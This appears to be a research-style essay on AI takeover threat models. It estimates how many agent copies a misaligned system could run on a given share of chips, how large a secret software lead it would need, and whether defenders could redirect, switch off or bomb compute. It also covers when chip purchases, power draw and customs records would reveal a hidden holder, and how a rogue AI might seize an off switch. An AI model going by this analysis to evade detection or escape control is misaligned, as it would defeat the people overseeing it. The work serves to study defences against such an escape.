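METR's threshold is 625 times the limit in the draft treaty and 1/160 of a leading developer's share. A rogue population with 10,000 H100e would need about seven and a half years to reach 10% of the total if its compute doubled every year relative to everyone else's, and a little over two years if it grew tenfold. Byrnes expects much faster growth, because the system he describes would take over existing chips. The conquistadors' route might not raise the AI's own share, since its human allies could keep their chips and use them on its behalf.

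## How far a small share can be stretched by copying and better software

The three views first disagree about how much work a given number of chips can do. A misaligned system could stretch a small share of compute in two ways. It can run many copies of itself, which may outnumber the people opposing it, though a rival with the same model and more chips could run more copies. It can also use better software than anyone else, so each chip does more work. In principle, better software could let 1% of the world's compute do as much work as the other 99%, but only while nobody else has that software.

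### Counting the copies

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The number of agents a fleet can run at once is

agents = chips × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per agent.

Whoever runs the agents chooses their speed. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) assumes each agent generates 35 tokens per second, about the speed of GPT-5.5 at the time.

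Output per chip is harder to estimate, because each chip serves many agents at once. Epoch AI modelled Kimi K2.6, an openly released model with a trillion weights, running on racks of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips. For each round of tokens, a rack reads the model's 500 gigabytes of weights from memory once, however many agents it serves. It also reads a separate record of each agent's session, which is about a quarter of a gigabyte for 8,500 tokens. Each of the few hundred agents after the first therefore adds very little to the data the rack has to read. In the simplest version of Epoch's analysis, total output levels off at about 870 agents per rack, when arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. Beyond that point, each extra agent slows the others down.

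After fitting its model to 111 test runs on real systems, Epoch AI cut its estimate for a rack of GB200 chips from 640,000 tokens per second to 400,000, enough for about 11,000 agents at 35 tokens per second each. The tests used systems much smaller than a full rack, so the estimate is still an extrapolation.

Longer sessions reduce the number sharply. Epoch AI estimates that the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could together produce 20 billion tokens per second if each request contained 8,000 tokens of input, 6 billion if it contained 25,000, and 500 million if it contained 128,000. At 35 tokens per second, that is about 168, 50 or 4 agents per chip. Each of these chips counts as roughly 2.5 H100e, which gives the following numbers of agents:

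| Compute, all in Blackwell chips | 8,000-token inputs | 25,000-token inputs | 128,000-token inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e (0.06% of operational compute) | 670,000 | 200,000 | 17,000 |
| 160,000 H100e (1%) | 11 million | 3.2 million | 270,000 |
| 1.6 million H100e (10%, about one leading developer) | 108 million | 32 million | 2.7 million |

Requests from coding agents average about 25,000 tokens, so the middle column fits that work best. Its figure for a leading developer is close to the 34 million copies that Karnofsky's 2022 assumptions imply, although he started from the brain's computing power.

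These are copies of Kimi K2.6, which scored 8 points below GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. Epoch AI guesses that GPT-5.5 is significantly larger. A system capable of a takeover might be larger still, and each chip would then run fewer copies.

A model's design can matter as much as its size. NVIDIA's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能* lists results from the industry benchmark MLPerf in which a GB300 chip produced about 8,700 tokens per second with DeepSeek R1 but only 270 with Llama 3.1 405B. Llama is smaller, but it uses all its weights for every token, while DeepSeek R1 uses a small fraction of its own. The Llama test also used long documents, so the design explains only part of the difference.

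Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) measures this more directly. The company replayed recorded sessions of coding agents, with requests averaging 27,000 tokens, and raised the number of simultaneous agents until the system became too slow. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, a GB300 could support 57.5 agents. This is close to Epoch AI's 50, but partly by luck, because the test used a larger model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and required speeds of 20, 60 and 180 tokens per second rather than 35. The agents also paused while their tools ran, which left the chip free to serve others.

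Each fast copy uses much more computing capacity than a slow one. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes a test in which a system built on Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips served 1,536 requests at about 32 tokens per second each. When it served only five, each ran at 161 tokens per second, but total output fell by 98%. SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview* lists 255 tokens per second for a B200 chip running DeepSeek V4 Pro at 75 tokens per second per agent, even with short inputs. At just over three agents per chip, 4,000 such chips would run about 14,000 agents. An AI that had to outthink its opponents during a crisis would have far fewer copies than one that could let them work slowly for months.

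### Old chips and new chips

The table assumes the holder has recent chips. In the same Artificial Analysis test, an H200, which counts as one H100e, supported only 1.4 agents. Ten thousand H200s would run 14,000 agents, while 4,000 GB300s, which also count as 10,000 H100e, would run 230,000. Nvidia tuned the GB300 setup itself and Artificial Analysis configured the H200s, so some of the difference may come from the tuning.

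Most of the rest comes from memory and networking. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX InferenceXv3* explains that long sessions fill a chip's fast memory with records of earlier text, so operators have to move some of them to slower storage.

Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index is an attempt to measure such differences. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, compares chips by their arithmetic performance, their memory and the links between chips. The index estimates how many agent requests a chip could serve at once and expresses the result in GB300 equivalents. Each modeled request adds about 1,000 new tokens to 262,000 tokens of stored context.

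By this measure, a GB300 is worth about 25 H100s, though its peak 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times as high. It is worth eight H200s, which have the same peak speed as H100s, so the index implies that better memory alone makes an H200 about three times as useful as an H100 for this work. The connections between chips also matter, since a GB300 in a rack of 72 has about 1.9 times the capacity of a similar B300 in a group of eight.

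In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li applied the index to all AI chips sold so far. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the world's capacity for agent work grew 4.6-fold, while its peak 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold. The 90% interval for the 4.6-fold figure is 4.2 to 5.1, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, a Russian news report on the analysis. Blackwell chips supplied about 73% of the agent capacity but only 50% of the peak capacity.

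A holder with 1% of the world's H100e would therefore have about 1.5% of the world's capacity to run agents if its chips were all Blackwells, and something like 0.2% if they were all H100s. A rogue population that can rent or steal only older hardware would be at a disadvantage. A developer with the newest racks gains a little, but far too little to make up for having only a tenth of the total.

The index measures what the hardware could do with suitable software. When Epoch AI checked it against a newer model, Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered about half the predicted throughput. The gap between the two growth rates should also narrow, because the move from the H200 to the GB300 raised capacity per chip eightfold, while Epoch AI expects the next move, to Nvidia's VR200, to raise it about 2.2-fold.

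### Thirty thousand agents at Anthropic

Anthropic has reported about 30,000 agents on its most-used internal platform. At the end of 2025, the company used compute equivalent to about 1.19 million H100 chips. If all of this compute had come from Blackwell chips running Kimi K2.6, it could have supported 2 million agents with 128,000-token inputs, or 24 million with 25,000-token inputs, which is about 70 to 800 times the reported number.

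The formula could still be right despite the difference, because Anthropic was using most of its fleet to serve customers, train models and run experiments. Thirty thousand agents would occupy about 1,500 H100e with the shorter inputs and 18,000 with the longer ones, or at most 1.5% of the fleet. If research agents used 3% of the fleet, as Dean guessed for a leading company in 2025, Anthropic could have run about 60,000 of them with the longer inputs, only twice the reported number.

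Anthropic's figure covers one platform, and its models may need more compute per copy than Kimi K2.6. The figure is still a useful correction to the large numbers in the table, which are for a fleet that only runs copies of a model.

### Effective compute

Copying alone can't help a small holder of compute catch up with rivals who run similar models on more chips. To catch up, the holder needs a higher output per chip.

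Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. If one developer's method reaches a given level of ability with half as many operations as another's, each of the first developer's chips counts double. A holder with 1% of the world's compute has as much effective compute as everyone else combined if its software is 99 times as efficient as theirs.

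To turn that factor into time, suppose that software everywhere improves threefold each year and the holder is ahead by a fixed number of years. To be 99 times as efficient, it needs a lead of ln 99 ÷ ln 3, or about 4.2 years. The same calculation for other shares and rates gives:

| Share of compute | Efficiency advantage needed | Lead at 3× a year | Lead at 6× a year | Lead at 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
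| 0.06% (10,000 H100e) | 1,600× | 6.7 years | 4.1 years | 1.8 years |
| 1% | 99× | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.1 years |
| 10% | 9× | 2 years | 1.2 years | 6 months |

A software lead has to be secret to increase a small share, because an improvement that everyone uses leaves the shares unchanged. Many improvements are public. NVIDIA's *数据中心深度学习产品性能中心* reports that GB300 racks produced up to 2.7 times as many tokens with DeepSeek R1 as they had six months earlier, mainly because of new software. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* also attributes the gain to software on the same hardware. Any customer with the same racks could install that software.

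Gains of that size also tend to come early in a chip's life, when programmers are still learning to use it, and they vary by task. On unchanged Nvidia hardware, training speed in the MLPerf tests of November 2026 rose by 20 to 85%, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*. For AMD's chips, the gain was about 20%.

In AI 2027, the leading company is at most nine months ahead of its American rivals. A nine-month lead would multiply its effective compute by 2.3 if software improved threefold a year, and by 22 if it improved sixtyfold. In the second case, a developer with a tenth of the world's compute would have more effective compute than everyone else combined, but one with 1% would still have far less.

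### Three, six or sixty times a year

The published rates differ so much partly because researchers measured different things. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI compared more than 200 results from language models released between 2012 and 2023. They looked at how well each model predicted the next word in standard collections of text, and fitted a curve relating that score to the model's size, training data and release date. The compute needed to reach a given score had halved about every eight months, roughly a threefold improvement a year. Their 95% interval was five to fourteen months, or an improvement of 5.3 to 1.8 times a year.

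That method measures progress in the main stage of training. It misses gains from later stages, such as reinforcement learning, that make a model better at tasks without necessarily improving its next-word predictions. Epoch AI's later estimate of about sixfold a year captures some of those gains because it combined many benchmarks into one measure of ability.

MIRI's governance team estimated from recent models that the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell by a factor of as much as 60 a year. For each level, the team found the least training compute any model had used to reach it so far, and measured how quickly that minimum fell. The estimates include gains from the later stages of training and from following other developers. Once a leader has shown that something works, a later developer can copy the approach or train a small model on a larger model's answers.

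The highest rate therefore mostly describes catching up. It is good evidence that a small group can soon reproduce what a large one has already done, but weak evidence that the small group could keep a secret lead, since some of the savings depend on having a stronger model to learn from. The same savings would help rivals catch up with it. For a holder trying to stay ahead of everyone, three to six times a year seems safer to assume, and at that rate a holder with 1% of the world's compute would need a secret lead of two and a half to four years.

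Falling prices can overstate gains in efficiency, because prices also fall when sellers accept lower profits. Epoch AI finds that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* shows much smaller and more uniform declines for openly licensed models, which many companies can offer, so some of the steepest falls may have more to do with competition than with efficiency.

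All these rates are for research done by people, with increasing help from AI. If AI researchers made software progress ten times faster, a lead that takes 4.2 years to build at the present pace would take about five months. A small holder could then close the gap by doing its own research, if the research didn't need many chips.

### Do researchers need chips?

AI research consists largely of trying ideas out. Testing a change means training models with and without it and comparing the results, which takes compute however clever the researcher is. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* cites media reports indicating that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went neither to serving models nor to training runs. Much of that compute probably went to research experiments. Dean guessed that experiments took only 4% of a leading company's compute that year, which looks too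 low unless he counted much of the same work as training.

Holders of a small share can run small experiments, but some improvements work in small models and fail in large ones. Grok 4, one of the largest models whose training compute Epoch AI has estimated, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. A holder with 10,000 H100e running at half their peak 8-bit speed would need about 19 months to repeat that run, or two months to run an experiment a tenth of its size. A leading developer with 1.6 million H100e could run the smaller experiment in nine hours. The training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, so an experiment that is a fixed fraction of their size needs more compute each year.

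Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, more researchers can make up for fewer chips without any fixed limit, but if it is below 1, the scarcer input eventually limits output.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and research compute in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, they examined how the companies changed their mix of the two as wages changed relative to the price of compute. Their basic model gave an elasticity of about 2.6. When they instead measured compute by how many experiments near the scale of the largest current models it could support, the elasticity was about zero, meaning that extra researchers couldn't replace missing chips.

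What a small holder could achieve depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute. Suppose that the two initially contribute equally to progress, and that the holder has a hundredth of its rivals' compute. With an elasticity of 2.6, it could match their rate of progress with about three times as much research labour. At 0.7, even unlimited labour would get it to only about 5% of their rate, and at zero it would be stuck at 1%. The result at 2.6 is hard to believe, since it implies that a lab could give up 99% of its chips and make up for the loss by tripling its staff. The estimate comes from companies that were all buying compute rapidly, and it may not hold for one that had almost none.

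Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argued in 2025 that compute was less of a bottleneck than older economic estimates suggest. Those estimates come mostly from industries where machines do a fixed job. AI researchers can choose better experiments, stop bad ones early and learn more from small models. As algorithms improve, the same chips can also train more models of a given ability. The argument is strong if small experiments are informative. If only experiments near the frontier count, each improvement means researchers have to test larger models. Whitfill and Wu's second version is meant to capture this effect, but data from four companies aren't enough to tell which version is right.

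A small holder has a further problem, because AI researchers also run on chips. If it has 1% of the compute and the same AI as its rivals, it has 1% of the research labour as well as 1% of the experiments. Its research effort is then a hundredth of theirs, whatever the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments. Substitution helps only if the system's copies are much better researchers than its rivals' AIs, the kind of advantage Byrnes expects a new type of AI to have.

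### Large holders gain first

Efficiency gains that are public don't close the gap either. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of cheaper training: more groups can afford to reach a given level of ability, and each group can reach a higher level for the same money. Two years after OpenAI trained GPT-3 for at least $4.6 million, another company claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price, but by then anyone spending $4.6 million could train a better model.

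Large holders are therefore usually the first to reach a new ability, including a dangerous one. The model assumes that everyone learns of improvements at the same time and uses only AI models they trained themselves. A system that stole a leader's weights would avoid the delay small holders face, and public models already shorten it. According to the same list of Epoch AI's findings, the best open models that run on a single consumer chip trail the frontier by a year or less. But a small holder a year behind the frontier is in a very different position from one with a secret lead of several years.

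In one scenario Pilz and colleagues describe, extra compute stops making models more useful, so leaders gain nothing from further progress and smaller groups catch up. Reading handwritten digits has been like this since the early 2000s, when programs passed 99% accuracy. Such a plateau is less plausible in a contest over power, where a slight advantage can be decisive. Even if every side had equally good models, those with more compute could run more copies, or faster ones, to detect and stop attacks.

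The exception is an attack that is much easier to make than to stop. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a model that designs a toxic agent that even a better model can't readily find a cure for. For such an attack, a small holder would need only enough compute to reach the dangerous ability once, before the larger holders had prepared for it, even if their effective compute was greater.

### Measurements that would narrow the range

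Developers could narrow the estimated range for the number of copies by publishing how many tokens per second each chip produces with their best models and how long a typical agent session lasts. Session length alone accounts for the fortyfold spread in the table. Outsiders already measure tokens per second for open models, but the largest closed models probably need more compute per copy.

Settling the dispute over experiments would require a trial inside an AI developer. The company could assign the same problems to two similar groups of research agents and give one group a tenth as much compute for experiments as the other. Under the same assumption of equal contributions, the restricted group would progress at a little under half the speed of the other if the elasticity is 2.6, and at a tenth of the speed if it is zero. Even a rough trial could distinguish these results, though it would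 have to include ideas that matter only in large models.

Secret software leads are the hardest to measure from outside. An independent evaluator with access to a developer's internal methods could train the same small model twice, once with those methods and once with the best public ones, and compare the compute each run needed. If the developer's methods were twice as efficient, a 1% share of compute could do about as much as a 2% share using public methods.

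## Whether the rest of the world's compute would be used in defence

A secret lead in software makes each of the attacker's chips count for more. The defenders' chips may also count for less than their number suggests, because most of them will be busy with other work. Suppose a misaligned system controls a share *f* of the world's compute, and a fraction *a* of everyone else's compute works on stopping it. Suppose also that it takes *k* units of defending compute to offset one unit of attacking compute. The two sides are evenly matched when

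*f* = *a* / (*a* + *k*).

If all the other compute takes part and a chip is equally useful to both sides, the answer is one half, as in the symmetry argument. Other assumptions give very different shares:

| Other compute used in defence | Defence ten times cheaper than attack | Equal cost | Attack ten times cheaper than defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| 10% | 50% | 9% | 1% |
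| 1% | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |

Assuming defence takes as much compute as attack, a takeover attempt using METR's threshold of 10,000 H100e would be evenly matched only if about one in 1,600 of the world's other chips worked on defence.

### Redirecting chips

If the misaligned system were at OpenAI, its best-equipped opponents would be the other four leading developers, which together used about 4.4 million H100e at the end of 2025. They would have to devote 40% of that to defence to match OpenAI's whole fleet, but only 0.2% to match a rogue population with 10,000 H100e. Defenders would therefore need to commit much of their compute only if the system started with a large share of the world's compute or had time to grow.

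An operator can quickly change what a chip does by stopping the current job and loading another model. A 100-gigabit connection can carry the weights of a model like Kimi K2.6 in 40 seconds. Copying them to thousands of machines takes longer, and engineers have to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips before it runs well on Google's or Amazon's. But much of the hardware is suitable. Even the algorithms behind an Instagram feed are now large transformers, as Epoch AI points out, and most language models use the same design.

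Getting permission would probably take longer. A cloud company owns its chips, but its customers have contracts to use them. The Colossus 1 deal shows that an entire data centre can change users without anyone moving a chip. But owners expect payment, and Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, more than it spent on all its compute in 2025.

In an emergency, the five hyperscalers could redirect most of the world's AI compute if they were willing to break contracts and lose revenue. The American government could also order them to, since most of the chips are on its territory, though it is less clear which legal powers it could use. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI, leaves open whether a president could halt AI development immediately. It lists the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct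 private industry, as one possible way to centralize control of compute.

Pooling compute could backfire if the chips went to the developer with the misaligned model, as in the White House plan in AI 2027. If that developer were OpenAI and it received 90% of American compute, its share of the world total would rise from 11% to about 65%.

### One model in several companies' data centres

Redirected chips help only if the AI running on them is on the defenders' side. All copies of a model have the same weights, so if training gave the model a dangerous goal, every copy has it, whoever owns the chips.

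OpenAI's 11% share of the world's operational compute leaves out the copies of its models that Microsoft runs for its own customers. Epoch AI estimates that these add around 25% to OpenAI's total, or 50% at most. With them included, OpenAI's models accounted for about 14% of the world's operational compute, and at most 16%. The same 25% addition would raise Anthropic's share from 7% to 9%. Some of this compute trains and tests models, so the share running finished copies is smaller.

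The step from 11% to 14% makes little difference to the balance of compute, but it matters more for who has to act. If OpenAI discovered a dangerous flaw, it could stop the copies it runs itself but would need Microsoft to stop the others.

Even on the higher estimate, 84% of the world's compute was used for something other than OpenAI's models. Rival developers train their own models with their own staff, and each would profit from exposing a competitor's dangerous product. Their models therefore act as a check on one another, provided they don't all have the same flaw. Suppose each of the five leading developers' models has a 20% chance of having a dangerous flaw. The chance that all five have one is about 1 in 3,000 if the flaws are independent, but 1 in 5 if they always occur together.

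Rival models are probably only partly independent of one another. Developers use similar methods and much of the same text, and some train their models on the answers of other companies' models, which makes shared flaws more likely. There is little evidence on whether rival models would share hidden goals, as opposed to ordinary mistakes. For now, defenders can reasonably hope that rival models are independent, but they can't count on it.

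Openly released models are harder to contain than either company's models because anyone can download and run them. A flaw in a popular one would be on many owners' machines, and no company could recall the model. Epoch AI thinks demand for open models may be surging.

### Turning the chips off

Defenders don't need more compute than an AI system if they can switch off the chips it runs on. Concentration makes that easier because there are fewer sites to shut down. All the compute OpenAI used at the end of 2025 would fit into four campuses the size of Project Rainier, although it is actually spread over more sites.

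MIRI's research agenda proposes preparing for this with what it calls an Off Switch, the technical, legal and institutional machinery that would let a legitimate authority halt dangerous AI development and use worldwide, for decades if necessary. The authority might be the American government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states. MIRI wants a long halt, but argues that people who disagree about the danger should still want the option to halt. The switch could have several levels, so that shutting down one rogue system wouldn't require stopping everything.

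Much of the technology for halting dangerous AI activities already exists. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades the readiness of the measures a halt might need. It finds no technological obstacle to tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres or restricting what happens inside them, for instance with kill switches. It gives its lowest grade to chips that report their own location, software that monitors workloads and controls on consumer hardware. A government could therefore switch off a large, known site fairly easily once it had the authority, but it would struggle to find undeclared chips.

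Barnett and colleagues draw the same distinction when they discuss emergencies. They consider it relatively straightforward to shut down a rogue AI that is confined to data centres. Investigators might trace it through its internet addresses, and cloud companies could check customers' identities to stop it from renting more chips. If it has spread to personal computers, it's unclear whether a shutdown is technically possible, and the remaining ideas are drastic, such as cutting off parts of the electrical grid.

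*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, examines three last resorts against a rogue AI that has spread around the world: setting off a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse to destroy electronics, shutting down the global internet, and sending a specialised AI to hunt the rogue. All three have mixed prospects of success and a significant risk of collateral damage. Only the specialised AI would use the defenders' compute, and the other two options could disable much of it.

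### Destroying data centres

Governments might also attack data centres they don't control. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that no great power will let a rival gain dominance through AI. They expect a threatened power to sabotage the rival's project first, starting with covert cyberattacks and bombing its data centres if necessary. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and think the leading AI powers are already in it. The idea has reached policy debates, if the AI-generated summary in OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026) is accurate. It describes a report from CNAS, a Washington think tank, that suggested such strikes.

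A simulation from July 2026 estimates how much delay they would cause. It takes the effective compute a country needs to build a superhuman AI researcher or a superintelligence, and projects how much compute the United States and China will have. It uses Romeo Dean's forecast for growth in the world's compute and assumes that China's share falls from about 14% to 9%. The simulation then removes some of a country's compute, which also slows its software improvements, and measures how much later the country reaches the target.

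| Targets | Compute removed | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Largest data centres | 50–90% of the country's existing compute | Very little |
| Chip factories | Most new supply, for years | Almost ten times as long at its peak, but short if the attack comes late |
| Both | Existing compute and most new supply | Hardly longer at its peak, but late attacks are more effective |
| Both, with continued attacks | 90% of existing compute, then 90% of new compute every month | The longest |

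The simulation suggests a delay of roughly one to five years. For an attack in the last year before superintelligence, the delay was at most three years in every scenario.

Destroying existing chips achieves so little because new chips soon add more compute than was lost. A country whose stock triples every year adds twice its current total within twelve months. If it lost 90% of its chips, it would be back at its old total in about seven months, and would reach three times that total only three months later than it would have otherwise.

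Pooling the surviving compute helps the defender even more. In the simulation, the attacked country can give nine tenths of its remaining compute to its leading company, which stops serving customers and does only research. Suppose that before the strike the company used 15% of the country's compute and 37% of that went to serving customers, leaving about 9.5% of the national total for research. If the strike destroyed 90% of the country's chips, the company would receive 9% of the original total, so its research compute would hardly shrink.

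An attacker would have to hit several dozen sites belonging to a nuclear power, which is a large risk to take for a delay of that length. The simulation may understate the delay, though, because it assumes that governments keep paying for new data centres after private investors are scared off. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, adds that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. A copy of the weights kept elsewhere would survive the bombing of the data centre where they were trained.

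These results apply to countries racing one another. A fugitive AI would be in a weaker position, because it would have no national chip industry and would have to rebuild from its own earnings. If its earnings let it triple its compute every year, losing 90% would set it back by more than two years. But a misaligned system inside a leading company could lose very little, because a frightened government might give it the surviving chips.

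### Knowing what to switch off

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists three conditions for an off switch to work: people must recognise the danger early, trace it to machines they can reach, and stop those machines without creating a greater hazard. This may be possible for a single model on known hardware. It is harder when several systems in different organisations are involved, or when people have already acted on what the AI produced.

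Dependence on the models makes the decision to switch them off harder still. At $2 an hour per H100e, needlessly switching off OpenAI's whole fleet for a day would waste about $84 million of compute, which is little compared with the damage a shutdown might prevent. Customers would suffer most of the harm, which would grow as hospitals, banks and power companies came to rely on the models. MIRI's research agenda leaves open how many false alarms would be acceptable, but warns that if the authority acts too late, "humanity loses".

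*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants played members of the US National Security Council and had to advise the president on how to respond. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Many thought that if a rogue AI was responsible, it had already spread so far that an effective response might be nearly impossible.

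The scenario assumed that the AI had spread widely, so the participants' pessimism is weak evidence about what a real rogue AI could do. Their confusion over whom to blame is more informative, because until defenders know what they are fighting, they use hardly any of their compute against it, and the attacker keeps growing. If defenders argued for three months over who was responsible, a rogue population growing tenfold a year would grow by almost 80% in that time.

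A misaligned AI might also take over the off switch. MIRI's agenda includes the question of how to secure the switch against an AI that wants to shut off everyone else's systems. If an attacker with 1% of the world's compute could disable 99% of the rest, its opponents would be left with about as much compute as it had. A small share could then be enough for a takeover because of the same switch that makes a large share easy to cut off.

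### Whether equal compute buys equal results

In cyber security, attackers and defenders can both use compute directly, because the same model can search software for flaws for either side. Suppose each side's chance of finding a given flaw first is proportional to the compute it uses to search. An attacker with 1% of the total would then find 1% of the flaws first, on average. If the software has 100 flaws, there is a 63% chance that the attacker finds at least one of them first. If it has 1,000, the attacker is almost certain to find some first, and the average is ten.

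If the defenders use only a tenth of their compute, the attacker finds about 9% of the flaws first. This calculation may overstate how well the defenders do, since finding a flaw doesn't fix it. Engineers have to write and test a repair, and every user has to install it. Until they do, the attacker can exploit flaws that the defenders found first.

The defenders have advantages that the calculation leaves out. They can often read source code that the attacker can't see, and can search for flaws before releasing software. One repair can protect millions of machines. An attack also exposes the flaw it uses, so the attacker may not be able to use that flaw for long. Getting into one system is also far from a takeover, since a network with several layers of protection can contain the intruder. A 1% share of compute may therefore be enough to cause a serious incident but too little to defeat the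 defenders in the long run.

A RAND paper discussed in *hardening against ai takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the EA Forum, expects practical safeguards to protect critical American infrastructure even against a superintelligence. The post points out that such safeguards, if they worked, would also protect people against a hostile state or company that controlled a superintelligence. MIRI's team is pessimistic about relying on defensive technology because some weapons, especially biological ones, seem much easier to make than to defend against. Both could be right about their own examples, because a software company can send out a fix overnight, while a new vaccine has to reach billions of people.

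The priorities of participants in the RAND exercise suggest that compute redirected after an attack begins would arrive late. They wanted rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, sturdier infrastructure and a detailed response plan, and the last two have to be in place before the crisis. The exercise examined decisions, so it can't show how much defending compute offsets a given amount of attacking compute.

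Some military systems take much longer to change than software. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), work on the first Columbia-class submarine, part of the American nuclear deterrent, formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. The class is due to serve until late in the century. If AI found a way to track or disable these submarines, it might be impossible to modify them fast enough. Even if the defenders had 99 times the attacker's compute and knew exactly what was wrong, they would still have to wait for a shipyard to make the changes.

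## Whether buying chips or drawing power would show

Defenders can redirect chips or cut off power only after they know there is something to stop. If a misaligned system has to acquire chips, the purchase will leave records with sellers, customs officers and power companies. How clearly it stands out depends mostly on its size.

The table uses three sizes from the dispute: METR's threshold for a dangerous rogue population, 1% of the compute running at the end of 2025, and 10% of that compute, which is about one leading developer's fleet.

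| | 10,000 H100e | 160,000 H100e | 1.6 million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of operational compute, end of 2025 | 0.06% | 1% | 10% |
| Share of chips sold in the last quarter of 2025 | 0.25% | 4% | 40% |
| Cost to buy | $180–310 million | $2.8–5 billion | $28–50 billion |
| Power | 11 megawatts | 175 megawatts | 1.75 gigawatts |
| Share of all data-centre electricity, 2025 | 0.02% | 0.3% | 3% |
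| Would public sales and ownership estimates show it? | No | No | Yes, but it could pass for a developer's growth |
| Would outsiders notice it as a single site? | Probably not | Probably | Almost certainly |

The sales row assumes that the industry sold about 4 million H100e in that quarter, the difference between Epoch AI's estimates of chips sold and chips running. The lower cost, about $18,000 per H100e, is calculated from server prices in a smuggling case described below. The higher cost, about $31,000, is the 2025 price of an H100.

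### Sales figures and their errors

*AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) shows that converting chipmakers' revenue into a number of chips can give a very rough estimate. AMD's MI325X chip may have sold for anything from $10,000 to $20,000, so the same revenue could mean twice as many chips at the lower price. The estimate for Amazon's Trainium chips had to be based on the size of two campuses that Amazon built for Anthropic. The paper concludes that Amazon had deployed between 2 and 3 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025. The difference of a million chips is equivalent to about 670,000 H100e, four times the middle holding in the table.

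Estimates of who owns the chips are rougher still. In April 2026 Epoch AI removed about 1 million H100e, or 5% of the world total, from its ownership data because it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice. A hidden owner's 160,000 H100e would be about a sixth the size of that error. Owners other than the five hyperscalers together held nearly 6 million H100e at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI has no full breakdown of the smaller ones.

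A purchase of 1.6 million H100e in one quarter would be hard to miss. The five hyperscalers together buy only a little over half of Nvidia's output, so a newcomer that bought 40% of the industry's output would have left some of them without chips they were expecting. Spread over all of 2025, the same purchase would have been about 12% of the industry's sales, close to Meta's estimated share of Nvidia's sales. OpenAI's fleet grew by nearly 1.4 million H100e that year, so growth on that scale would not necessarily look unusual.

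A holding of fixed size also gets harder to see as the market grows. If quarterly sales kept growing at Epoch AI's rate of about 2.5-fold a year, chipmakers would sell about 10 million H100e in the last quarter of 2026, and the three holdings would equal 0.1%, 1.6% and 16% of that quarter's sales.

Rental prices reflect everyone's demand. Suppose a hidden tenant takes some chips off the market, and each 1% cut in the supply left for others raises the price by about 1%. Taking 10,000 H100e from the 16 million running at the end of 2025 would then raise the price by less than 0.1%, taking 160,000 would raise it by 1%, and taking 1.6 million would raise it by 11%. If the price were twice as sensitive, taking 1.6 million would raise it by 23%, still less than the roughly 30% rise reported for 2026, which a general shortage of chips can explain without any hidden tenant.

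### Customs records

Trade statistics are a second way to count chips. The Federal Reserve (2026), for example, charts the world's AI-related imports month by month. Published statistics give totals by country and product type but don't name buyers, so a purchase stands out only if it is large for the country that receives it.

In March 2025 Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia, up from $402 million a year earlier. Lennart Heim, who studies compute governance, spotted the jump in Taiwan's figures, and Tom's Hardware then reported it. Buying 160,000 H100e would cost as much as one and a half to three months of shipments at that record level. The same purchase could make little difference to the totals for the United States, which receives most of the world's AI compute.

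The jump was easy to see but hard to interpret. Tom's Hardware asked whether Malaysia was trying to become a cloud computing centre or was being used by smugglers to move chips elsewhere. Both explanations had some merit. By January 2026, one Malaysian campus, DayOne Nusajaya, had about 280,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI.

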